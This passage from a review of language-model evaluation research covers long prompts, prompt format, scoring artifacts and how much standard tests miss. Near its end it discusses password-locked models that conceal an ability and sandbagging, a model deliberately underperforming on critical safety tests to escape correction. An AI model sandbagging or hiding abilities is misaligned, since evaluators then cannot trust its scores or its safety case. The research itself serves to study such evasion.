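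The difference from *Reasoning Shift* probably comes from the added text. A model has to work out which numbers on a page matter before it can dismiss any of them, whereas it can dismiss Shakespeare at once, as Qwen3-32B did the few times it mentioned the plays.

Fang and colleagues found that correct solutions usually copied more of the relevant facts and less irrelevant text. They then trained models with a reward for copying relevant facts and a penalty for copying irrelevant text. Across five tests with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 74.8% with this training, compared with 70.2% after training on correct answers alone. With the reward but no penalty, it averaged 61.9%. Reciting evidence before solving a task could fail in a similar way if the model recites too much.

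Telling a model not to copy may not be enough. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several prompts failed to stop models from writing out large parts of a list. Some open models found the right place in the list but then kept repeating the same line. Cutting old text from the context during a long solution seems more promising. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), keeping only the most recent reasoning substantially reduced repetition on mathematics problems. On a set of puzzles, models trained to summarise their progress gave up less often than models that kept only the latest text.

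### Removing text and repeating it

Context files raised agents' costs by about a fifth, so saving money is another reason to shorten prompts. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six programs that shorten prompts automatically, mostly by deleting words that seem unimportant. The table gives average scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku with about half of the text removed. GSM8K prompts are short, and the other two columns come from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long prompts.

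| Prompt | GSM8K accuracy | Questions on several documents, F1 | Tasks with examples, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.7% | 0.095 | 33.4% |
| Words removed at random | 3.0% | 0.108 | 35.6% |
| LLMLingua | 29.7% | 0.319 | 62.0% |
| LongLLMLingua | 21.8% | 0.334 | 64.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that moderate compression can improve results on long prompts. Random deletion also shortened the long prompts but barely changed scores, which suggests that the choice of words mattered more than the reduction in length. LongLLMLingua uses the question to decide what to keep, and it also reorders the documents. However, random deletion must also remove useful words, so a benefit from the shorter prompt could have offset the harm from losing them.

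The scores for the original prompts also look too low. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 reached 40.7% on GSM8K in 2022, yet three later models averaged 33.7% here. If, for example, the scoring program often failed to extract their answers, some of the apparent gains on long prompts may come from answers that were easier to extract.

Adding text without new information can improve scores. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven models the whole prompt twice. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved scores in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly lowered them in none. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21.3% to 97.3%.

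A model reads a prompt from left to right, so it processes the list before it reaches the question asking for a particular name. When the prompt is repeated, the question comes before the second copy of the list. Repetition made little difference when models reasoned step by step, and padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), however, filler made up of the numbers 1 to 100 raised accuracy in many leading models.

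### Four explanations for the losses

Long prompts can lower scores because the model fails to find the evidence, because other text distracts it, because the evidence is too far from the question, or because it reasons for less time. These causes can act together, and different experiments seem to expose different ones.

Failed retrieval is most plausible as an explanation when the irrelevant text resembles the evidence. In *Logic Haystacks*, Sileo (2026) found that models already struggled to pick out the relevant statements among 128 similar sentences. But failed retrieval can't explain every error. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when it gave the wrong answer. Failed retrieval also doesn't easily explain why Llama and Mistral lost accuracy when blank space came first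 and the evidence was next to the question.

Experiments that hold length constant support the distraction explanation. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) kept the prompt length and the position of the evidence fixed while dividing the text among more documents, and performance fell by up to 20%. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of five small open models. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" weakened the models' support for "Berlin". When the researchers stopped about ten of a model's attention components from attending to the irrelevant text, the model recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost on four tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that attending to the text causes part of the harm.

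In Liu's most dramatic result, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when sentences of the form "The secret code of the … is …" replaced the neutral padding. This is weaker evidence for distraction than it appears, because many of these prompts gave the river several different codes without showing which was correct, so a careful human reader would also have had to guess. In shorter prompts where no other sentence gave a code for the river, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

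Du and colleagues found a smaller loss when they moved the blank space to the front, which is part of the evidence that distance matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusted how Qwen2.5-7B represents token positions to suit each question. The model's average score on NoLiMa, a test in which the evidence shares few words with the question, rose from 28.5% to 46.1%. Editing the input text instead raised it to 41.1%, so much of the benefit was available without changing the model. Masking isolates the effect of distance best, but Liu's results make it hard to know how far that evidence applies to ordinary prompts.

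Shortened reasoning can't explain the MMLU losses in Du and colleagues' study, because the prompt told the models to give only the number of the correct option. Shortened reasoning is a better explanation for the losses on the olympiad problems. It may also cause retrieval errors, since *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could solve some retrieval problems only with enough reasoning.

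But shorter reasoning is not always harmful. After an unrelated earlier exchange, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and its score fell by only 0.9 points. GPT-OSS-120B scored 72.5% after an earlier exchange, using about 4,500 reasoning tokens per question, and 57.6% after a long Shakespeare text, using about 3,700. This small difference in reasoning length seems unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, so the long text probably also made the reasoning worse.

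### Results on newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 can handle very long prompts, but they sometimes lose accuracy. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over networks of facts hidden in long texts. As the prompt grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. That drop was not statistically significant, but it would matter if it were real. Both models may already have lost accuracy before 200,000 tokens, the shortest length in that comparison.

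*General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy at much shorter lengths, as prompts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and made least use of evidence in the middle. According to *LEAPS* (2026), which includes GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, models now recall facts from long prompts well but still get worse at harder tasks, such as keeping track of changes. Unlike Rodionov and colleagues, these studies didn't compare each question alone with the same question after padding, so they can't show how much the newest models would gain from a shorter prompt.

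## Experiments that change only the format

A tester can keep a prompt's content and length nearly fixed and change only the layout, the phrasing or the required answer format. Early experiments that did this found score differences of more than 70 percentage points. Later experiments found that much of the effect came from the programs that read the answers, though some of it remains when people mark them.

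### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote rules for generating prompt layouts that mean the same thing. The rules vary the separator after a label such as "Answer", the spacing between fields, capitalisation and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification tasks, they tried ten random layouts and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for Llama 2 13B was 76.

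Very small edits to the format could change accuracy greatly. One task asks the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. With "passage:" and "answer:" as labels, accuracy was 4.3%, and removing the two colons raised it to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the first format must have made the model favour wrong categories, perhaps by leading it to put nearly every passage in the same rare category. In another task, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

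Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 percentage points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points with a different layout. Both leads were statistically significant in three quarters of these reversals.

The spread depends on how many layouts the tester tries, since a larger sample is more likely to include layouts with very high or very low scores. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 percentage points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2. The two models' results can't be compared directly, because Sclar and colleagues scored them differently. For Llama, they checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability, while for GPT-3.5 they required the reply to begin with the exact answer.

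Across the 53 tasks, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points when the program required an exact match, but only 11% did when it compared probabilities. So even in this first study, part of the sensitivity came from how the program scored the answers.

### The character between examples

Su and colleagues wrote prompts containing several example questions with answers, and changed only the single character that separated one example from the next. They tested 30 characters, such as a new line, a comma or a hash sign. The table shows the results for four models, with ranges in percentage points.

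| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score | MMLU range | ARC-Challenge range | CommonsenseQA range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% (ampersand) | 52.0% (new line) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% (question mark) | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1% (dollar sign) | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

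On CommonsenseQA, the larger Llama model's scores varied at least as much as the smaller one's. On ARC-Challenge, however, changing the character made little difference to the scores of three of the four models.

Su and colleagues' full MMLU results support only a weaker version of their claim that the choice of character can put any model in the lead. When the three small models all use the same character, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B leads only if the models use different characters, which would not be a fair comparison.

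GPT-4o's scores ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign, the widest range on MMLU. But 27 of its 30 scores were between 65% and 79%, so the other three characters produced most of the range. The standard scoring program also failed to read GPT-4o's replies, so the researchers wrote their own, and they don't report how many replies it could read with each character. GPT-4o may have answered just as well with a question mark but phrased its answers in a way their program couldn't read.

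Telling the model which character separates the examples raised average MMLU scores by about 3 percentage points for the two Llama models and 14 for Qwen. The range of scores narrowed to about 16 points for Qwen but hardly changed for the Llama models. On CommonsenseQA, the added line raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 29.9% to 57.8%. But the line also described the prompt as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may have helped more than identifying the separator.

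One result in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the rest. After ordinary training on a public set of instructions, the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with each of the 30 characters. The choice of character barely affected its score, and it beat the 8B model's best score. The appendix doesn't give the 3B model's scores before this training, so the training may not be the reason. Still, a 3B model shouldn't normally beat an 8B model from the same family, which suggests that something else in the test setup was lowering the 8B model's scores.

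### Five ways to ask for an answer

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) varied the answer format and recorded how often the scoring program could read the answer. The seven tests were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and four others with yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Four older open models answered 200 questions from each test five times in each of five formats, giving 140,000 replies.

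| Format | What the reply must contain |
|---|---|
| Plain | Only the final answer |
| JSON | One JSON object with the single key "answer", and no markdown |
| Structured | Labelled lines, including one for the answer |
| Structured with delimiters | An answer line between a start marker and an end marker |
| Deliberate | Reasoning, then a final line with the answer |

(JSON is a standard way of writing data so that other programs can read it.)

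The instructions differ in length, so Mehta added blank space to bring every prompt for a test to the same number of characters. The token counts still differed, typically by about 4%. The average result was almost unchanged when the analysis included only the 61% of cases where they differed by no more than 5%. Differences in length therefore can't explain much of what follows, although Liu's padding experiments suggest that blank space can itself affect a model.

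Mehta defines two measures for each model and test:

Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) = highest parseability − lowest parseability

Both use the highest and lowest values across the five formats. An FSI of 0.20 means the best format scored 20 percentage points above the worst. The table gives averages over the seven tests.

| Model | Mean FSI | 95% interval for FSI | Mean PSI |
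|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.607 to 0.872 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.554 | 0.418 to 0.655 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.088 to 0.379 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.024 | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.003 |

Format hardly affected Qwen's scores, and the model's true sensitivity may be even lower than it appears in the table, because the highest of five noisy scores will nearly always exceed the lowest even if the formats are equally good. If each score had an independent standard error of 1 percentage point, chance alone would produce an average range of about 2.3 points.

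Phi-4 was at the other extreme. When asked for JSON, it began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence (a row of backticks that marks text as code), which the instructions had forbidden. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%.

That score says almost nothing about what Phi-4 knows. Random guessing would average about 31% on these seven tests, so even a model that knew nothing should do far better than 0.7%, provided the program could read its answers. Phi-4 also clearly knew many of the answers. Accuracy can't be negative, so a mean FSI of 0.763 implies that its best format averaged at least 76.3%. The score becomes easier to interpret when broken into two parts:

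accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable replies

Phi-4 scored roughly 0.7% in JSON because only 2.8% of its replies were readable, and 25% of those were correct. The 25% isn't a good estimate of its knowledge either, because the few readable replies were unusual for this model. Someone building software that accepts only strict JSON would still want to know that Phi-4 broke the format rule, but a small program that removes code fences might solve most of the problem.

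Mehta also reports a strong correlation (0.825) between parseability and accuracy across all combinations of model, test and format. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the program marks every unreadable reply as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed parseability. Comparing the accuracy of only the readable replies in each format would be more informative.

The limit of 24 tokens per reply, or about 18 words, is a more serious problem. The deliberate format requires reasoning before the answer, and a solution to a GSM8K problem usually takes several sentences. A model that followed the instructions would often run out of room before reaching its answer. The shared limit therefore penalises formats that need more space, and may account for some of the measured sensitivity. Repeating the experiment with room for several hundred tokens would show whether it does, and would take little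 compute.

A reply that the scoring program can parse may still not contain an answer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that models sometimes copied the answer template from the prompt. The scoring program, which looked for the last boxed answer, then treated the template as the model's answer. Such a reply would be counted as a success in a parseability figure.

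### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They wrote 12 versions of the prompt for each of six tests and gave them to seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 mini. They scored the answers with conventional methods where these existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked it whether the reply matched the correct answer.

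The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than scoring a written reply. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", because the model's output is then likely to begin with "I", and the probabilities of the bare letters may mean little.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy with the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. So large a spread within that range means that many scores were near one end or the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the method seems to have worked with some prompts and failed completely with others. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

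Hua and colleagues also say that the judged scores varied by 0.17, or 17 percentage points, but this can't be right. For 12 scores with a range R, the standard deviation is at least R/√24, which would be 3.5 points here. A standard deviation of 0.5 points allows a range of at most about 2.4 points, so the intended figure was probably 0.017, which strengthens their argument.

Model rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both prompts.

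| Test | Conventional scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two columns of figures give the fair comparison, because adding three stronger closed models makes the ranking easier to reproduce with any scoring method. On GPQA-Diamond, the ranking of the four open models still varied a good deal depending on the judge.

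On the mathematics test, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the judge or the conventional program, which simplified expressions and recognised equivalent ones. Careful scoring rules can evidently replace a judge when the answers are well defined.

The objection also applies to older models. Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 37.1% with conventional scoring and 55.9% with the judge, while the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points. Hua and colleagues didn't rescore the layouts that Sclar and colleagues used or the separators from the single-character study, so their result doesn't show how much of those effects would disappear. But the absolute scores are a reason for suspicion, because Llama 3.1 8B scored about 83% on ARC-Challenge with the judge and at most 47.7% in the single-character study. The two studies presented the questions differently, and that difference mattered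 far more than any choice of separator.

### Sensitivity that remains after better scoring

A model's average score can stay the same across wordings even when its individual answers change. If it answers only the first of two questions correctly with one wording and only the second with another, it scores 50% both times. The range is zero, although the wording affected the result on both questions.

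The human marking in the study by Hua and colleagues shows this happening. People marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each test, with all 12 prompts. The mark was the same with every prompt for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, so Gemma 2 got nearly half of these difficult questions right with some prompts and wrong with others. The researchers treat the agreement as evidence that prompts have little effect, which is reasonable for average scores but not for someone who asks a single question. The models were set to always choose the most probable next token, so random variation between repeated replies doesn't explain the differences.

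Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures how much of this variation an average conceals:

hidden share = 1 − (gap between best and worst wording on the whole test) / (average gap between best and worst wording on each question)

The hidden share is zero when one wording is best for every question and another is worst for every question. It averaged 54% across 11 tests and four small models, so a tester who compared only overall scores would have missed, on average, more than half of the sensitivity to wording.

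Some effects on average scores also persist in newer models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that requiring structured output lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 5.3 percentage points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A control prompt contained the same information in ordinary prose, so longer or more detailed instructions shouldn't explain the loss. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of this size needs repeated runs or several years of problems to be convincing.

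*Capacity, Not Format* discusses other studies that found smaller effects. One reports that structured output mainly hurts open models, and that letting a model reason before formatting its answer recovers most of the loss. Another, a causal analysis, found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Capacity, Not Format* argues that strong models may seem unaffected because the tests are too easy for them. That would fit the results on GPQA-Diamond, where Gemma 2's answers changed most often.

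Model judges also make mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), describes judges that favour an answer because of its position, length or style, or because it resembles their own writing. Position matters only when a judge compares two replies, so it doesn't affect the marking by Hua and colleagues, but style could affect it because different prompts produce differently styled replies.

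The judge mostly agreed with people. Cohen's kappa was at least 0.98 on four of the six tests, 0.86 on the mathematics test and 0.67 for short free-form answers about stories, where people agreed with each other about as closely (0.69 on a related measure). The choice of judge still affected how sensitive one model appeared to be to the prompt. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across prompts was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o mini marked them. Its average score was slightly lower with its own marking, so there is no sign that it favoured its own answers.

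Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that researchers publish the exact prompt template, the order of the answer options, the number of prompt versions and the method for combining their scores. If reasonable changes to these choices reverse a ranking, they recommend that researchers report the reversal instead of presenting a single ranking.

### Rewording medical questions

A doctor may write "dyspnoea" where a patient writes "shortness of breath", so a model's sensitivity to wording could matter a great deal in medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another rearranged the sentences. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% with the original wording to 94–95% with rearranged sentences.

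The results table contains no accuracy figures. The numbers in the conclusion match the response rate, which Alkaeed defines as the share of replies that are valid. For GPT-3.5, this rate fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with rearranged sentences. A valid reply can still give the wrong diagnosis, so these figures don't show how often rewording changed a correct answer into a wrong one. A worked example contradicts Alkaeed's definition by counting a wrong diagnosis as a failed response. But if the response rate did measure correctness, GPT-3.5 would have answered 99% of these exam questions correctly, which is implausible for a model of its age. With 100 questions, a rate of 95% also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

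Two of the models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, were designed to represent text for other programs, not to write replies. The paper doesn't explain how they produced replies.

Some of the synonyms also change the meaning. Alkaeed gives the example of "stethoscope" replacing "auscultation", but a stethoscope is an instrument and auscultation is the act of listening to the body. Schreiter's experiments with technical vocabulary had the same problem. A real failure would look like the worked example, in which a model that had correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease chose pulmonary oedema after the sentences were rearranged. To measure how often this happens, a doctor would have to confirm that both versions of each question mean the same thing, and researchers would then count the answers that change.

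### Training models to ignore wording

Training a model on several wordings of each question could reduce the effect of wording on its answers, but Sadrieh found that the wordings partly work against each other during training. Each wording produces small adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth.

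Sadrieh's main method first discards the smallest fifth of the adjustments. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total adjustment and averages only the adjustments in that direction. Sadrieh tests the method on four models trained on 48 datasets and then given 11 tests not seen in training. For the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, the variation between wordings on each question fell by nearly half.

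The advantage disappeared at 8 billion parameters. Size may not be the reason, because Sadrieh trained all the parameters of the small models but only a small set of added parameters in the large ones. The larger models were steadier whatever the training method. Mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, though it did little to make individual answers more consistent.

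A model that answers more consistently can still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama 3.2 1B's answers had varied most. After training with the new method, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but at least one of those four answers was wrong.

The gap between the best and worst wording also remained large, at 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B. These scores measure how closely the written reply matches the reference answer. When Sadrieh instead checked which permitted answer each model gave the highest probability, the gap shrank for all four models. Hua and colleagues found that a similar method exaggerated sensitivity, but many of their prompts required a set phrase, which made a bare letter an unlikely reply. Sadrieh argues that ranking the permitted answers hides failures users would see, because a model in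 use has to write its own answer. In the replies Sadrieh read, the models answered in the expected form, so at least some of the remaining gap probably comes from wrong answers rather than misread ones.

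## Experiments that measure how much a standard test misses

A wrong answer, even when scored correctly, shows only that the model failed with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. Researchers have measured what a standard test misses by improving a default configuration and seeing how much the score rises. They have also deliberately hidden an ability in a model to see which methods recover it. The gaps they found range from almost nothing to most of a model's ability. A careless search for better prompts can also produce a false gap.

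### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that solves an unfamiliar problem without a lucky guess has shown that it can solve it, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because an untried prompt might have worked. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. Proving that a model lacks a capability would therefore mean ruling out every reasonable prompt.

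A hospital can often ignore this difference, because it will use the model in much the same configuration that it tested. The difference matters more when a developer tests whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, gets a low score and concludes that the model is safe to release. Leaving chance aside, the relevant scores are in this order:

score in a standard test ≤ best score found so far ≤ best score any user could reach

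The safety claim is about the score on the right, but the developer has measured only the score on the left. Better elicitation raises the middle score, but we can't use it to measure how far that score still is from the one on the right.

### Early estimates

Improvements are hard to compare across tests because five points on one may represent more progress than five points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a common unit. Suppose better prompting raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and reaching 60% with the old prompt would take a model with five times the training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is then 5.

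Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments, and could often estimate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain from using tools was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Putting worked examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, but smaller gains on other tests. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many tests.

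A typical new technique would probably add less than the survey's figures suggest, because they come mostly from the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers seldom publish a prompting method that doesn't work. According to the elicitation protocol from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. If that range comes from the survey, as seems likely, the protocol presents minimum figures as a range with an upper limit.

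METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran an experiment with versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web (METR, 2024).

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, simple harness | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release of GPT-4, same harness | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, METR's best harness | 38% ± 6 |

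The best harness had more tools and better prompts. At each step it also generated eight possible actions, and a second model picked one. These changes added 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's own training had added about 25. METR tentatively concluded that a tester can't easily improve a model dramatically if its developer has already trained it well as an agent.

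The 25-point gain may be too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model. The gain could be larger on dangerous tasks, because OpenAI had probably done less to improve performance on those than on ordinary tasks like these. METR also tried two publicly available harnesses, and both did noticeably worse than its simple one, so a tester can evidently lower a score by accident.

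### Larger budgets

METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task in that study, and scores had levelled off by that point. Newer models can make use of far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The harness summarised earlier work when the context became too long, and a model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. The table compares each test's usual budget with the enlarged one.

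| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Increase | Mean gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | +0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | +1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | +11.9 |
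| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | +0.3 |

(HealthBench gives partial credit, so its gain is in points on its own scale.)

The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence about the value of a larger budget, because the budget less than doubled. HealthBench is the only test on which a very large budget increase made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from just 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved. The study reports an uncertainty of 11 points for that gain.

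The size of a gap also depends on which configuration counts as standard. Published TerminalBench runs have used the equivalent of about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the table shows the gain from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could conclude that the standard test misses nothing or that it misses a great deal.

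AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The effect is large enough to change a safety decision. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% probability. For the leading models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached 8 hours, a leading model would fall well short of that threshold when tested with 2.5 million tokens but far exceed it with 50 million.

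A small budget can also understate progress between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. For cybersecurity models released over the past year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Newer models did better on average, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

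Changing the harness has less predictable effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's harnesses with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI make for their models. Claude Code did not improve Claude Opus 4.5's results, and Codex did not improve GPT-5's, although one of METR's harnesses does little more than let the model act, show it the result and repeat. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 also scored about the same in two harnesses when it had no skills to load, but its scores differed when it did.

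A small gap may only mean that the test is too easy to leave room for improvement. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimated ability from records of how models solved easy questions. A judge model compared these records in pairs, and its comparisons were used to predict performance on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so this method can also miss new abilities.

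### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

When testers improve a default configuration, they never learn how much further the score could rise. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose full ability they knew. They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

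The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and covered programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU. Further training on good solutions brought the models close to their full scores on every task except finding faults in code. For tasks with long answers, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

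Training on weaker solutions recovered less of the locked models' ability. With solutions from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their full ability, however many solutions they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model before testing it for dangerous abilities, and that their result weakens the conclusions from such a test. The same problem would arise if a model were better at a task than the people who write its demonstrations.

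The experiments also tested reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours its successful attempts. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in finding faults, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because such a model produces few successful attempts for training to favour.

This study can't show that further training is a better elicitation method than prompting. The locked MMLU models answered badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered example, because their training had covered that case. However, Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, and they consider these models a poor fit for testing prompting methods.

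Abilities that are hidden naturally may also be harder to recover. The researchers had trained most of the models to perform well on the tasks before or during locking, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with a made-up task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

A model could also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Clearer instructions or better background information won't fix this. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that further training can remove sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. A model that underperformed only on a few critical test questions might escape correction.

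### Revealing an ability or supplying it

A prompt, like further training, can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knows. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore count only prompts that don't effectively provide the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

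Under METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines, whether a tester should add information to a prompt depends on how widely that information applies. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, the tester can add a few lines to every prompt to fix the problem. METR calls such failures "spurious", along with refusals, software faults and answers in the wrong format. If the model lacks a fact that only one task requires, the failure counts as real and the tester does not correct it. Under this rule, a tester could tell the model how to use a calculator but could not give it the equation for adjusted calcium. METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

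METR's rule is easy to apply, but it classifies text without regard to what the model already knows. In SciPredict, most of the experts' background only reminded the strongest models of facts they already knew, but the rule would exclude it because every fact was specific to a task.

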